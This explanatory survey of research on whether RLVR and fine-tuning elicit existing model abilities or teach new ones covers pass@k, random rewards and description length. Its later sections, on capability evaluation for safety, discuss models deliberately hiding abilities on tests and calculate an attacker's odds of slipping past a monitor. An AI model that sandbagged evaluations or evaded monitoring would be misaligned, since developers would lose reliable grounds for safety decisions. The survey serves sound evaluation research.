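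A pair of Llama-3.2-3B models showed a similar pattern on MATH-500. Their published scores are 0.6% for the base model and 50.0% for the trained one. After extra training to prepare them, the models scored 40.5% and 46.3%, so the gain shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. The trained model scored lower after this extra training than in its developers' report, which suggests that the two sets of scores come from different procedures. Some of the shrinkage may therefore come from testing both models in the same way, as in Chandak and colleagues' comparison of baselines.

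Training on the test questions may itself teach models new skills. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500. The models scored almost the same on the other half, so they had not just memorised answers to particular questions. But a model that had learned algebra from the first half would also do better on the second, so the check doesn't rule out such learning.

The source of the rewards is better evidence. Apart from one known answer, the training can only reinforce what the model already produces. On each problem, it pushes the model towards its most common answer, right or wrong. The prepared score should therefore be close to the share of problems on which the model's most common answer was already right, unless practice on some problems helps with others. On this reading, a majority vote by the base model could have achieved most of the published gain.

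The method can fail badly when the early votes are uninformative. On a test of clinical diagnosis, Wang and Heckel left out the step with the known answer, and Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up answering "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. It scored 25.0%, about what a constant answer would score. The weakness of supervised preparation is that the result depends on the training data. The MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four datasets they used.

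### Answers within the base model's reach

In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) follow individual questions instead of preparing the models. They call a question *realized* if the model answers it correctly under the default procedure, and *reachable* if at least one of *K* samples is correct. The share of reachable questions is pass@k with *k* = *K*. The table shows the realized and reachable shares for mathematics problems from the DART-Math collection.

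| Base model | Further training | Realized before | Realized after | Reachable before | Reachable after | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | RLVR (DAPO) | 55.0% | 69.7% | 96.0% | 82.7% | 200 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR (SimpleRL) | 68.3% | 80.3% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 200 |
| OLMo | RLVR | 12.7% | 25.3% | 74.0% | 60.7% | 64 |
| OLMo | SFT | 12.7% | 62.0% | 74.0% | 82.0% | 64 |

Totals alone would leave the same doubt as a crossover, so Li and colleagues compared the results question by question for DAPO and SimpleRL on DART-Math and GSM8K. In each of the four comparisons, the trained model gave 11 to 68 correct answers that the base model had not given by default. The base model had produced each of them at least once in 200 samples.

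This is good evidence that RLVR mostly made these models more reliable, but the test left little room for new abilities to appear. Qwen2.5-32B had already reached 288 of the 300 DART-Math questions before training, so only 12 remained on which training could show a new ability. The criterion also favors the base model, because a single lucky guess in 200 samples counts.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain most of the result, because training tended to bring out answers that the base model already gave often. Among questions that the base model got right in more than 35% of samples but not by default, the trained models answered 85% to 92% correctly. Some of the gain is probably format gain, because on questions that were reachable but not realized before training, a trained model given the base model's prompt produced only 41% to 50% as many correct answers as it did with its own.

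In another experiment, which involved no training, Li and colleagues collected questions on which a model ranked the correct option first but wrote a wrong answer. In six cases, switching off one block of the network corrected 68% to 92% of these failures and made at most 12% of a separate set of correct answers wrong. Switching off a block adds no new facts, so this is unusually direct evidence of an ability that the score didn't reflect. But such failures met the researchers' criterion in only 35 of 303 evaluations, so they can't explain gains in general.

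### Training with random rewards

Mao and colleagues remove the answer key from training by using random rewards, as Shao and colleagues did. They prove that such rewards carry no information about correctness, because replacing the answer key with a different one would change nothing in the training. If the model still improves, the improvement must come from what it already had and what the prompts contain.

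Researchers trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B with either correct or random rewards and measured accuracy on new arithmetic problems after 500 steps. Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, the average gain was only 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones. At the end of the main stage of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points to a starting score of 2.5%, while random rewards added only 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a shorter stage that followed and used more carefully selected data, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

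The eight runs behind that last average fell into two groups. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to where they began. The effect also appeared and disappeared during mid-training. Across twelve checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

A further experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests what the random rewards change. They replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the number after hash marks. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%. A model can hardly learn arithmetic from random tokens, so the gain is strong evidence that it could already do much of the arithmetic. The training may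 have changed only how it worked through problems and where it put the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned only a better way of choosing its output, and they suggest measuring pass@k to find out.

A large average gain from random rewards therefore supports elicitation, but a small one shows very little. The checkpoint at the end of main pretraining gained 4.3 points with random rewards and 79.5 with correct ones. It may already have had the ability, with random rewards too weak to bring it out, or the correct rewards may have taught it the ability. The average over all runs is the right figure to use because picking the best run requires the answer key, which brings back the information that the random rewards were meant to exclude.

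### How much information the training supplied

Another approach is to ask how much a model had to learn from its training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits. Just before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, the negative log-probability of the correct label. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of 50% costs 1 bit and a probability of 93% costs about 0.1. They add up these losses over *n* examples, then subtract what *n* new examples would cost the finished model:

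excess description length = sum of losses before training on each example − *n* × final loss on new examples.

In the invented example below, a model trains on 100 yes/no questions, starting from a probability of 50% for each answer.

| Case | Losses during training | Sum | 100 × final loss | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | 4 at 1 bit, then 96 at 0.1 | 13.6 | 10 | 3.6 bits |
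| Taught | 80 at 1 bit, then 20 at 0.1 | 82 | 10 | 72 bits |
| Random labels | 100 at 1 bit | 100 | 100 | 0 bits |

The elicited and taught models have matching losses at the start and end of training, but the taught model took in 20 times as much information. Random labels contain nothing that would help on new questions, so the result is zero however long training lasts.

Elicitation can take so few bits because the examples only have to show the model which of its existing abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues note that the desired answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may settle which. In teaching, the model often has to see many separate parts of a task before it can handle new cases, so the excess description length *per example* can rise at first as the training set grows. In elicitation, it falls from the start.

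The companion study, *Bits That Count*, reports that reaching comparable performance takes orders of magnitude less information when training elicits an existing ability than when it teaches a new one. In the experiment that best supports this, Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance reduced the information it needed from later training by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

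Excess description length depends on the training method as well as the model, so comparisons are fair only when the method is the same. For example, if the elicited model in the table were trained at a lower learning rate and needed 16 examples instead of 4 to reach the lower loss, its excess description length would rise from 3.6 to 14.4 bits. Learning an answer format also adds bits, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. Their theory covers supervised fine-tuning, so it can't yet be used to classify a gain from RLVR.

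A low value also doesn't prove that the ability was already there, because some new skills are simple. A model that can count letters but has never seen a particular game might learn the game's one rule from a single example. The value would correctly be low because the model needed little information, but most people would still say that the model had learned something new. This case may differ from pure elicitation only in how much was missing.

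### Whether a base model is trying to answer

All of these comparisons start from a base model's answers. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that such answers are poor evidence of ability if the model has only been pretrained. Pretraining rewards likely continuations of a text, not correct answers. A textbook may print a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake, so "C. This is incorrect because..." can be a likely continuation of "Answer:". If the model writes this, an extractor would still record C as its answer.

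Chan and colleagues gave 13 such models 7,600 pairs of prompts. A typical valid prompt was "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," which the model should continue with "Sam made dinner." The invalid version replaced the second sentence with "Sam made dinner." Nothing follows about Ann from this, but most models usually completed the same word pattern with "Ann had lunch," which is a fallacy. A test containing only valid prompts would have given these models high scores, whereas balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on the two kinds of prompt, would have put many of them near 50%.

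The experiment shows that a model can produce a correct continuation without logical reasoning. It doesn't show that the pretraining objective is the cause, because Chan and colleagues didn't test models trained to follow instructions, which might make the same mistake. They also accept that scores after pretraining can help predict scores after further training. It is hard to dispute their narrower point that when a score rises, some of the gain may come from the model attempting the question more often.

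Pass@k reduces this problem because a model that attempts the question in only some of its samples still passes if one of those attempts is correct. Train-before-test addresses it more directly by first training every model to attempt the questions.

### From a measured score to an upper bound

The difference between elicitation and teaching matters for safety because someone with a few examples and little computing power might bring out a dangerous ability that a model already has, whereas teaching the same ability would take more data. A developer who wants to argue that a model is safe may therefore need to show that the ability is absent.

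A test score can't show this by itself. If a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, it can solve at least about that many, allowing for luck. Better prompts, more attempts or further training might raise the figure, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. The safety argument needs an upper bound, which the methods above don't provide either. They can show that an ability was within reach, but a failure may only mean that the method was too weak.

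Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from an AI safety organisation, accordingly defines a capability evaluation by its purpose. The evaluation should produce a number that the model's score on some measure of risk will not exceed in a particular use. The post sets out what has to be true before fine-tuning can supply such a number:

- If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it must also do so on the training tasks.
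- The training signal must penalise this underperformance.
- The training must actually remove what it penalises.

Each condition can fail. If a developer has only ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the model may be hiding its ability on just one of the other five. Human demonstrations may be worse than the model's own best strategy, and imitating them would then lower the score without any visible sign of failure. A few demonstrations may also not be enough.

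Tests on models with deliberately hidden abilities can show whether an elicitation method usually works, but not that it recovers abilities whose true size is unknown. Redwood Research therefore suggests leaving a safety margin between the measured score and a dangerous level. The margin also has to cover future methods. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the evaluation as fine-tuning improves and respond if the score rises. Once it has published the weights, it can still repeat the evaluation but can't withdraw the model, and it also has to consider abilities that others could teach the model.

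### One attempt or many

The choice between pass@1 and pass@k depends on how much a failed attempt harms the attacker's chances and whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run attacks on a private copy, where a failure does little harm and a success is obvious. The relevant figure is then pass@k, with *k* equal to the number of attempts the attacker can make. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts looks weak by pass@1 but has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

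Extra attempts help an attacker much less if failures can alert a defender. Suppose each attempt to get past a monitor succeeds with probability *p*, leads to detection with probability *q*, and otherwise lets the attacker try again. The chance of success before detection is *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*). With *p* at 2% and *q* at 20%, this is 9%, even with unlimited attempts. If every failure leads to detection, the attacker's chance of success is just pass@1.

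Failures may also do little harm but be hard to recognise. A user who asks for a technical procedure and can't tell a working one from a faulty one gains little from a hundred versions. In Li and colleagues' results on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B answered 13.3% of the questions correctly by default and 44.7% in at least one of eight samples (pass@8), but a majority vote over the eight was right on only 18.7%. Pass@8 would greatly overstate what a user who can't recognise a correct answer could get from the model, though not what someone with an answer checker could get.

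When pass@k is the right measure, putting an upper bound on it takes far more than *k* attempts. If 300 independent attempts at a task all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. But a model with a rate just below 1% would still almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that pass@k is below 5%, the tester needs about 58 × *k* attempts that all fail, or about 58,000 if an attacker can try 1,000 times. Even then, the bound applies only to the prompt, tools and training that the tester used.
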